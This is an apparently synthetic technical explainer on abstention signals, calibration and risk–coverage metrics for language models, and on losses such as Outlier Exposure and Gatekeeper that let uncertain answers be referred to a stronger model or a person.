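# Training Language Models to Signal Likely Errors, and When the Signals Can Trigger Referral

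## What an abstention signal is and what referral needs from it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Some of its answers are wrong but often read as fluently as the right ones. An abstention signal is any output of the model (a number, a special symbol, a sentence) that its operators use to decide not to rely on an answer. They can then refer the question, which means passing it to a stronger model or a person, called the receiver.

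Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A signal selects 200 of the questions for referral, including 120 that the model answered wrongly. Users then see the other 800 answers, of which 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. Choosing 200 questions at random would have caught about 40 wrong answers and left about 160 among the other 800, so the error rate would have stayed at about 20%. The signal is useful but far from perfect, since 80 wrong answers still reach users and 80 right answers go to the receiver unnecessarily.

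### Coverage and risk

Selective prediction, the study of predictors that may decline to answer, is half a century older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a classifier f, which produces an answer, paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system gives that answer and 0 when it returns "don't know". Coverage is the expected value of g, which is the share of questions the model answers itself. Risk is the error rate on those questions. In the example, coverage is 80% and risk is 10%. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold, and moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage.

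Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, has to be read together with its accuracy on those answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Counted over all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These numbers don't show which model is better at picking out its own errors, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if its operators kept only its answers to the 5% of questions where it was most confident. Determining which is better requires comparing the models at equal coverage.

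For that purpose Zhang and colleagues split risk r at coverage c into parts:

r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention, A is the net gain from answers that training has corrected (as a share of the questions answered), and D is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. For our 1,000 questions, r₀ = 0.20, c = 0.80, A = 0 (because the answers have not changed) and D = 120/200 = 0.60, so r = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Withholding answers at random gives D = 0.20 and r = 0.20. At fixed coverage and with unchanged answers, one signal can beat another only by having a higher D.

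### The probabilities behind an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The system then picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Generating a twenty-token answer therefore produces twenty probability distributions, each over tens of thousands of possible tokens.

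Three quantities describe such distributions. Cross-entropy, which ordinary training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from another distribution q, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much p differs from q and is zero only when they are identical.

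When q is the uniform distribution over C options, the KL divergence is log C minus the entropy of p. For four options with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, the maximum possible is 1.39, and the divergence from uniform is 0.45. Pulling a distribution towards uniform is therefore the same as raising its entropy, and several training methods for abstention depend on this.

### Three forms of signal

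The signal that takes the least extra computation is confidence calculated from the output distribution, which the model already produces when it answers. For a classifier, Geifman and El-Yaniv use the highest probability assigned to any class, which they call the softmax response. For longer outputs, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, compute the entropy at each token position, average it over the answer and reverse the sign, so that a higher value means more confidence. But the probability of a token is not the probability that a statement is true. For example, a model may split its probability between starting a reply with "Paris" and starting it with "The capital", even when both replies would state the same fact.

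A second form is a dedicated token or sentence, such as "I don't know." Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as refusal to answer and treat it as a spectrum, with partial cases where the model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Their survey gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no answer or is unclear, the model is likely to be wrong, or the reply would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. A model that refuses for safety reasons may well have been able to answer correctly, so an operator who counts every refusal as a sign of error will misjudge the signal and probably refer the wrong cases.

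Another signal is the confidence report, in which the model gives the probability that its answer is right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design in which the model always gives both an answer and a probability. The operator decides whether to withhold the answer only at deployment, by comparing the probability with a threshold.

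In practice, these forms differ in how much the operator can change after training. With a score or a report, one model can serve both a hospital that needs a low error rate and a search tool that can accept a higher one, each with its own threshold. When a model has learned to write "I don't know" by itself, training has fixed its coverage, so it gives one point on the risk-coverage plot instead of a curve. If the operator can read the probability of the abstaining token, a threshold on that probability restores some control. To compare the two kinds, Zhang and colleagues set the score threshold to match the coverage of the model trained to abstain, then compare the two risks.

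### Signals available without training the model to abstain

Training a model to produce a signal is worthwhile only if that signal works better than those available from the same model without the training. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison with four estimators that are common in the literature.

Mean log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in its final answer, averaged over those tokens. The average excludes tokens from the preceding reasoning, although they still influence the probabilities.

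For P(True), the model is given the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt, without a reference answer, and asked whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability of the reply "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to a question disagree in meaning. Zhang and colleagues sample ten more answers to each question and group two answers together when each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. The entropy is zero if all ten agree, about 0.80 if they fall into groups of seven, two and one, and 2.30 if no two agree. Low entropy counts as high confidence. This method avoids the problem of the two openings about Paris, but it requires ten extra generations per question and comparisons between them.

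A probe is a small classifier fitted to the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing its output. Zhang and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the response, using answers already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. The probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but unlike the other three estimators it needs labelled examples. This extra information could explain part of its advantage when it outperforms a method that had no labels.

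### Chow's rule

How unsure a model must be before abstaining pays depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, and let u be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score of answering is

u × 1 + (1 − u) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)u − λ.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when u > λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in papers from 1957 and 1970. The threshold is 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.5 for λ = 1. With no penalty it is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

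Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, run the same calculation backwards. They propose that tests for language models state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, much as some school examinations have penalised wrong answers. A target of 0.9 then means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

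Older work usually states the rule in terms of costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to a ratio of two differences in cost. The numerator is how much more an abstention costs than a right answer, and the denominator is how much more a wrong answer costs than a right one. Answering is better than abstaining when the chance of error is below that ratio. If we treat scores as negative costs, the ratio is 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 4 this is 0.2, so the chance of being correct must be above 0.8, which is the same threshold as before.

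With λ = 4, the model that answers all 1,000 questions scores 800 − 4 × 200 = 0. Referring 200 questions at random also gives a score of about 0, since the model then gives 640 right answers and 160 wrong ones. With the signal, it gives 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones and scores 400. But 80 of the 200 withheld answers, or 40%, were right. Under Chow's rule, answering such a group raises the score when λ is below two thirds, so using the signal with the same threshold would then lower the score.

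The rule compares λ/(1 + λ) with the true probability of being right, which is unknown. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that this probability is particularly hard to estimate with deep neural networks. But the decision only requires knowing whether it is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

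Operators can choose the cut-off in two ways. They can take the model's confidence at face value and set the cut-off at 0.8, which works if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Or they can use the score only to rank answers and set the cut-off using questions whose answers they already have. The second way also helps when nobody can assign a value to λ; Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an automatic driving system that hands control back to the driver. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual versions of this method: maximizing coverage within a fixed limit on risk, or minimizing risk at a fixed coverage.

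Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure is of the former kind. It sorts a labelled sample by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the search range. At each step, it uses the observed errors to compute an upper bound on the true risk. In 2017 they applied it to an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set a target risk of at most 1%, to hold with 99.9% certainty. At the threshold the procedure chose, the classifier answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

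### The four premises of reliable referral

The case for training a model to signal its errors, and for letting the signal trigger referral, rests on four premises:

1. Ranking. The signal places wrong answers below right ones more often than chance would.
2. Threshold. Some cut-off separates them well enough that both the remaining errors and the needless referrals are affordable.
3. Persistence. The ranking and the threshold hold on the inputs met in use.
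4. Receiver. Whoever gets the referred cases does better on them than the model would have done.

The argument needs all of them, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

The choice of signal alone can make a large difference to ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on the same network at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. The error rate was 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that adjusting the scores afterwards does not fix ranking errors if the adjustment preserves their order, because the same answers still come last.

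A signal can rank likely errors well and still require too many referrals to be practical. On an easier version of the ImageNet task, where a prediction counts as right if the true label is among the top five guesses, Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure could guarantee an error rate of 2%, but only by withholding about four images in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on who has to review the withheld images. Rabanser and colleagues consider a small model that uses a fifth of the computation of a large one. If the small model refers everything, the pair uses 1.2 times as much computation as the large model alone and is no more accurate.

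Referral needs the signal to remain reliable on new inputs. The guarantee in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure assumes that the labelled sample and all later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, but users' questions do not meet this assumption. Rabanser notes that when the inputs change, confidence estimates can become unreliable in either direction, and the system then abstains far too often or accepts inputs unlike anything in its training data. An average over all inputs can also hide a small group on which the signal fails.

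The model had 80 of the 200 referred questions right in the 1,000-question example, so referral raises the total number of right answers only if the receiver gets more than 80 of them right, or 40%. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the large model makes no mistake that the small one would not also make. That is a reasonable simplification for two models of very different size, but less so for a tired reviewer with a long queue. The receiver's average accuracy is not enough to show whether it will exceed 40%, because the referred questions are not a random sample. Operators can only learn how the receiver does on them by checking those answers.

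## Calibration and ranking as two measures of tracking error

A confidence score can track error in two ways, and a model can be perfect at one and useless at the other. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, name these as the two main factors in judging uncertainty estimates: calibration, the match between confidence and error rate, and discrimination, another word for ranking.

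Suppose Model A answers ten questions, reports a confidence of 0.7 each time and gets seven right. Model B also gets seven right, but it reports 0.99 on those and 0.90 on the three wrong ones. Model A's reports are accurate, since 70% of its answers are right, but an operator cannot use them to choose which answers to refer, because any threshold keeps all ten or none. Model B is badly overconfident about its wrong answers, yet referring every answer below a threshold of 0.95 sends exactly the three wrong ones to the receiver.

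Model B is the better choice only if the operator sets that threshold from labelled examples. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.8. An operator who applies it and treats the reports as accurate probabilities lets Model B answer everything, for a score of 7 − 4 × 3 = −5, and refers everything from Model A, for a score of 0. Raising the threshold to 0.95 gives Model B a score of 7. Good calibration lets an operator calculate the right threshold from the penalty, but the score achievable with that threshold depends on how well the reports rank right answers above wrong ones.

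### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that nobody can check calibration directly on a finite sample, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual estimate, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence. For each bin it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

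ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Model A has one occupied bin, with accuracy and confidence both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. With ten equal bins, Model B has a gap between accuracy and confidence of 0.01 on seven answers and 0.90 on three, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is low when a model's answers at each confidence level are correct about as often as that level states. It doesn't measure whether confidence varies between questions, so a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question gets an ECE of about 0.

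### How binning changes the value

Model B's ECE of 0.277 depends on the bin boundaries. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper edge but not their lower one, so confidences of 0.90 and 0.99 fall in different bins when there are ten. With five bins, both fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1. The average confidence in that bin is 0.963 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE drops to 0.263 even though the model has not changed.

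Wide bins hide calibration errors that cancel out. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 98% of the time, the bin shows a gap of zero even though each half is off by ten points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found this effect in an image classifier on ImageNet. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

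Small samples inflate the ECE estimate. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 0.7 confidence to each of ten answers will often get six or eight right instead of seven, and its ECE across such samples averages about 0.11. Model A's score of exactly 0 is therefore partly luck. With 1,000 answers, the average falls to about 0.01. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and consistently measured substantial error.

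"Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation" found that estimates of calibration error are less biased when bins hold equal numbers of answers than when they have equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. The paper's own estimator uses as many equal-count bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. For ten image classifiers, the paper compared the method chosen using each estimator with the one chosen using a more careful estimate of the true error. Standard expected calibration error (ECE) led to the same choice for three classifiers, and the paper's estimator did so for seven.

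*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier trained on the model's output probabilities. For the usual absolute calibration error, the classifier only has to determine whether each true probability is above or below the reported one, which is easier than estimating the true probability. Equal-width bins are still common, and *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests confidence scores for image classifiers, uses 15. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in calibration error between models therefore means little unless both were scored with the same bins on a large sample.

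### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 and Model B scores 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.90² = 0.243, so Model A does better again.

If an answer is right with probability q and the model reports p, the expected Brier score is

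q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at p = q, so the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other report. Cross-entropy (also called log loss) is strictly proper too. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that only the true probabilities minimize it in expectation. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not strictly proper, because its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). For any q above one half, the best report is therefore 1, and a model trained on this measure would learn to report certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

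Strict propriety protects against misreporting, but it does not put the model with the better ranking first. To see why, group the answers by reported confidence. Let w be the share of answers in a group, p the report, o the share of right answers in the group and ō the share of right answers overall. The Brier score then splits exactly:

Brier = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, and it lowers the score. The last depends only on the model's overall accuracy. Model A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and Model B's is 0.243 − 0.21 + 0.21. Model B's groups differ in accuracy as much as possible, so its resolution cancels the last term and its whole score comes from miscalibration. Its penalty for miscalibration (0.243) is slightly larger than its gain from perfect separation (0.21).

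Resolution differs slightly from ranking because it doesn't depend on whether right or wrong answers get the higher confidence. If Model B had reported 0.90 on its right answers and 0.99 on its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.21, but a threshold would refer the right answers first.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues object to using the Brier score or log loss to compare abstention signals, because both measures mix calibration with ranking (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). Neither measure applies to a score that isn't a probability, such as semantic entropy. The Brier score is more useful as a training target, because it rewards confidence that matches the model's accuracy and separates questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

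### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed by pairing every right answer with every wrong one. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Models A and B each have 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Model A scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and Model B scores 1 because the right answer has higher confidence in every pair. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC works for any kind of signal. Rabanser and colleagues measure the overlap between the confidences of right and wrong answers for a similar purpose.

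An AUROC of 1 means that a good threshold exists but doesn't give its value. AUROC also doesn't measure the model's accuracy, so a model with many easily spotted errors can score higher than one with a few that are hard to spot.

The same AUROC can also mean very different workloads. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the signal flagged 120 of 200 wrong answers (60%) and 80 of 800 right ones (10%). Suppose a better model makes only 20 mistakes on those questions and the signal keeps the same rates. It then refers 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so about 11% of the referred answers are wrong, compared with 60% before. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason when the target cases are rare and false alarms must be limited. As language models make fewer errors, a good AUROC becomes a weaker guide to whether the referral workload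 is manageable.

### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows the operator how many answers each confidence threshold would keep and how often those answers would be wrong. It plots the error rate among the k most confident answers, for every k. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates, and lower is better. For Model B the error rate is 0 for the first seven answers, then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, so the AURC is 0.065. Model A's answers are all tied in confidence. *ShiftGuard* handles ties by taking the expected error rate under a random order, which for Model A is 0.3 at every k, so its AURC is 0.3.

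| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.277 | A |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 | A |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.698 | A |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.065 | B |

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that risk can be any measure of loss, not just an error rate. This makes the risk coverage curve more flexible than AUROC, which requires every answer to be either right or wrong.

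*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with that of an ideal signal, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. For a model with accuracy a, the ideal signal gives no errors up to coverage a and an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. In the earlier example, a model with 80% accuracy had a risk of 10% at 80% coverage, where the ideal is 0, so the gap was ten percentage points. The average of this gap over all coverages is called excess AURC.

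Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap not only to poor ranking but also to questions with no predictable answer, limits of the model, small samples, imperfect training and changes in the inputs. If two experts would answer a question differently, no one can tell which answer the test will mark as correct, even from a perfect estimate of the chance of being right.

### Rescaling that keeps the order

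Operators can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model, for example by temperature scaling. For a single yes/no score, such as the probability that an answer is right, this method converts the probability p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides the logit by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. The operator chooses T on labelled examples, usually by minimizing log loss. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it reports 0.90 and 91% of the time when it reports 0.99. Setting T = 2 changes those reports to 0.75 and 0.91, which match the model's accuracy.

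Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves the order of the scores, including the order within each right–wrong pair, so AUROC doesn't change. The k most confident answers also stay the same for every k, so the risk–coverage curve doesn't change, and an operator who sets a threshold by coverage refers the same questions.

Model B needs a stronger correction. Temperature scaling leaves any probability above 0.5 above 0.5, while Model B's wrong answers belong near 0. With T = 3 its Brier score improves to 0.159, but its ECE rises to 0.327. Platt scaling, which temperature scaling simplifies, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 13.6 turns 0.99 into 0.992 and 0.90 into 0.008. The ECE is then about 0.008, the Brier score is below 0.0001 and the AUROC is still 1. No such function can help Model A, because it gives every answer the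 same score and any function would return ten equal scores again. (A real operator would fit the two numbers on many more than ten answers and check them on others.)

Some calibration methods lose part of the ranking by tying answers that had different scores. Histogram binning does this by replacing every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for abstention. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can also tie two answers but never reverses their order.

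Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank when the signal is the highest probability from a softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for several options into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three options, in which one input has scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of both lower-scoring options for the first input. For the second input, one of those options was already almost as probable as the top one, so mainly the other option's probability increases. The order cannot change this way with only two options, because the highest probability then depends on a single difference between scores.

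Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, since any two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. But moving from T = 1 to T = 3 swaps every pair whose crossing point lies in between, and there could be many such pairs. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks and left excess AURC largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. These were image classifiers, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so anyone who applies a softmax temperature to one should recompute the ranking.

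Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017, when they found that the large image classifiers of the time were markedly overconfident. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image classifiers at that point were among the best calibrated.

### Criticism of AURC and the proposed replacement

AURC gives great weight to errors made with high confidence. The most confident answer is kept at every coverage, and at low coverage few others are kept with it, so if it is wrong, the whole left side of the curve rises. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses this by weighting each error by the negative logarithm of the share of answers with higher confidence. An error has a weight of 4.6 if only 1% of answers have higher confidence, 0.69 if 50% do, and 0.11 if 90% do.

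Two more models, each with ten answers and three mistakes, show the effect. When the answers are ranked from most to least confident, Model C's mistakes are in places 1, 9 and 10, and Model D's are in places 5, 6 and 7. Model C orders 14 of its 21 right–wrong pairs correctly and Model D orders 12, which gives AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.57. But Model D has the lower, and therefore better, AURC (0.197 against 0.324) because Model C's most confident answer is wrong.

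Traub and colleagues propose to average a different quantity over all coverages: wrong answers given, as a share of all questions instead of only those answered. They call the result the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC). When answers are simply right or wrong,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is accuracy. This is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. An error's weight now falls in a straight line with its rank, and improving either accuracy or ranking always improves the score. Model C gets 0.115 and Model D 0.135, in agreement with AUROC.

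In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues also found a reversal like the one between Models C and D. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because of a handful of its 446 errors. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Question sets for language models can also contain wrong reference answers, and AURC would heavily penalize a model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question.

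AUGRC has its own limits. For right-or-wrong answers, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so it adds no information to a paper that reports both. An operator may also want confident mistakes to carry a large weight. At 40% coverage, Model C gets one of four answers wrong and Model D gets none wrong, while at 70%, Model C gets one of seven wrong and Model D gets three. A hospital that accepts only the most confident answers should choose Model D, regardless of the models' AUGRC scores.

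An average over all coverages isn't enough to make a choice like this. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk when coverage is picked at random, but no operator picks it that way. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that had a good area under the curve because it did well at 50–70% coverage, but did poorly at the operating point of 80%. *ShiftGuard* reports the risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC, so readers can look up the part of the curve they need.

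Another problem is that some errors are more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while one makes more serious mistakes. A wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong film date when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The proof covers every measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, so it applies to AUROC and to AUGRC with right-or-wrong scoring. Traub and colleagues' general definition of AUGRC allows errors to be weighted by severity, if someone can supply the weights.

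### Comparing models that answer different shares of questions

A model that has learned to abstain by itself may give no score for ranking its answers, and studies of such models usually report a single figure over all questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that any such figure has to assign a value to an abstention. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy over all questions, as a right answer in the hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly), and as halfway between the two in accuracy minus hallucination rate.

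These choices determine which model scores better in the earlier comparison, where one answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first has the lower hallucination rate, while the second has higher accuracy over all questions and a larger difference between accuracy and hallucination rate (64 points to 4.9). All these results mostly reflect how often each model answers.

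A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining at random, without identifying any errors. If a model with 80% accuracy withholds half its answers this way, its hallucination rate falls from 20% to 10%, its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, and the difference between the two falls from 60 points to 30. Accuracy on the answered questions stays at 80%, which is fair in this case. With any useful signal, however, that figure rises as the model answers fewer questions, so a model that abstains often can outscore a better one.

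The remedy is to compare risk at matched coverage, as Zhang and colleagues do for trained abstention and a score threshold. At 5% coverage, the first model in the example would be better if more than 1% of the second model's most confident answers were wrong.

An operator can compare the two models at 5% coverage by lowering the second model's coverage, but cannot compare them at 80% if the first model provides no score for the questions it declined. Even at equal coverage, the models may answer different questions, and one may have a lower risk because its answers are better, not because it is better at selecting which questions to answer.

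Sample size matters most at low coverage. Five per cent of 1,000 questions is 50 answers, where a single mistake means a risk of 2%, so a test of that size is too small to distinguish 99% accuracy from 97%. Coverage also drifts if the operator sets the threshold on one set of questions and applies it to another. Rabanser and Papernot estimate that it typically deviates from a target c by on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m) for m labelled questions, or about two percentage points for a target of 80% and 500 questions. Ties can make it impossible to match coverage. Model A reports 0.7 all ten times, so its coverage can only be 0% or 100% unless the operator breaks the ties at random.

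## Losses that pull wrong answers towards a uniform distribution

Ordinary training raises the probability of the right option on every example, including the ones the model gets wrong. Some methods instead train the model partly towards a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. When an output is close to uniform, even its most likely option has a low probability, so a threshold on that probability can flag the output. Researchers first used the uniform target to make classifiers less confident on unusual inputs, and later applied it to a model's own mistakes.

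### From unusual inputs to the model's own mistakes

A classifier divides all its probability among the classes in its training data, even when an input belongs to none of them. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes may label a picture of a circuit board "frog" with 95% confidence. To reduce such confidence, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took working classifiers and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further. They used two sets of data at once: ordinary labelled examples, and a large collection of unrelated inputs, or outliers. The loss is

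mean of −ln p(right class) over ordinary examples + λ × mean of −(1/C) Σ ln p(c) over outliers

where C is the number of classes and the sum runs over all of them. The outlier part is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the model's output. With four classes it is 1.39 for a uniform output, the lowest possible value, and 1.82 for an output of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The number λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, values they chose because accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

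Lee and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and colleagues credit with the uniform target, had applied it to artificial images generated by a second network trained alongside the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues found that varied real data was enough. For training outliers, they used a huge collection of small web images with their CIFAR-10 classifier and sentences from Wikipedia with their text classifiers. They then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier that had not been in training. AUROC, here the chance that an unusual input gets lower confidence than an ordinary one, rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.827 to 0.977 for a classifier of newsgroup posts. Images distorted with noise did not work as training outliers, because the classifier memorized the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

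An ordinary question that the model gets wrong is not an outlier, so these results don't show that the method catches mistakes. *GATEKEEPER* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025), previously titled *I Know What I Don't Know*, applies the uniform target directly to mistakes. Its method needs labelled examples to identify wrong answers, but no collection of outliers.

Outlier Exposure still trains the model towards the right label on every ordinary example and applies the uniform target only to other data. Gatekeeper replaces the right label with the uniform target on each ordinary example that the model gets wrong, which causes the method's main drawback.

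### Gatekeeper's loss

Gatekeeper starts from a small model that has already learned the task and leaves the large model, which receives the referred cases, unchanged. For each training example, it checks whether the small model's most probable option is the right one. Over N examples the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ [ α × (−ln p(right option)) if the prediction is right, or (1 − α) × KL(p‖U) if it is wrong ]

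Here p is the model's output distribution, U is the uniform distribution, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The cross-entropy raises confidence when the prediction is right, and the KL divergence pushes the output towards uniform when it is wrong.

If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.36 when the top option is right, and the divergence from uniform is 0.45 when it is wrong. With α = 0.5, these contribute 0.18 and 0.22 to the loss. With α = 0.1, they contribute 0.04 and 0.40, so training mostly lowers confidence on mistakes. No value of α is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training. As α approaches 1, wrong answers have almost no effect on training, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy they have the largest effect.

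The loss groups training examples by whether the model's current answers are right or wrong, so an example can move between groups during fine-tuning. If the model gets every training example right, the uniform term is zero and has no effect on training.

For text, Rabanser and colleagues apply the same loss at each token. A prediction counts as right if the most probable token matches the reference answer at that position. They sum the loss over positions and average over examples without dividing by length, so a 200-token answer adds 200 times as many terms as a one-letter answer.

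After fine-tuning, the operator sets a threshold on the small model's confidence, which is the softmax response for a classifier and the negative average entropy for text. The decision doesn't involve the large model, so the signal takes little compute.

### How hard the loss pushes on a confident mistake

Outlier Exposure and Gatekeeper both pull the output towards a uniform distribution, but they measure the distance to it in opposite directions. Outlier Exposure uses the cross-entropy from uniform to the output, which grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero. Gatekeeper uses the KL divergence of the output from uniform, which is at most ln C for C options, or 1.39 for four.

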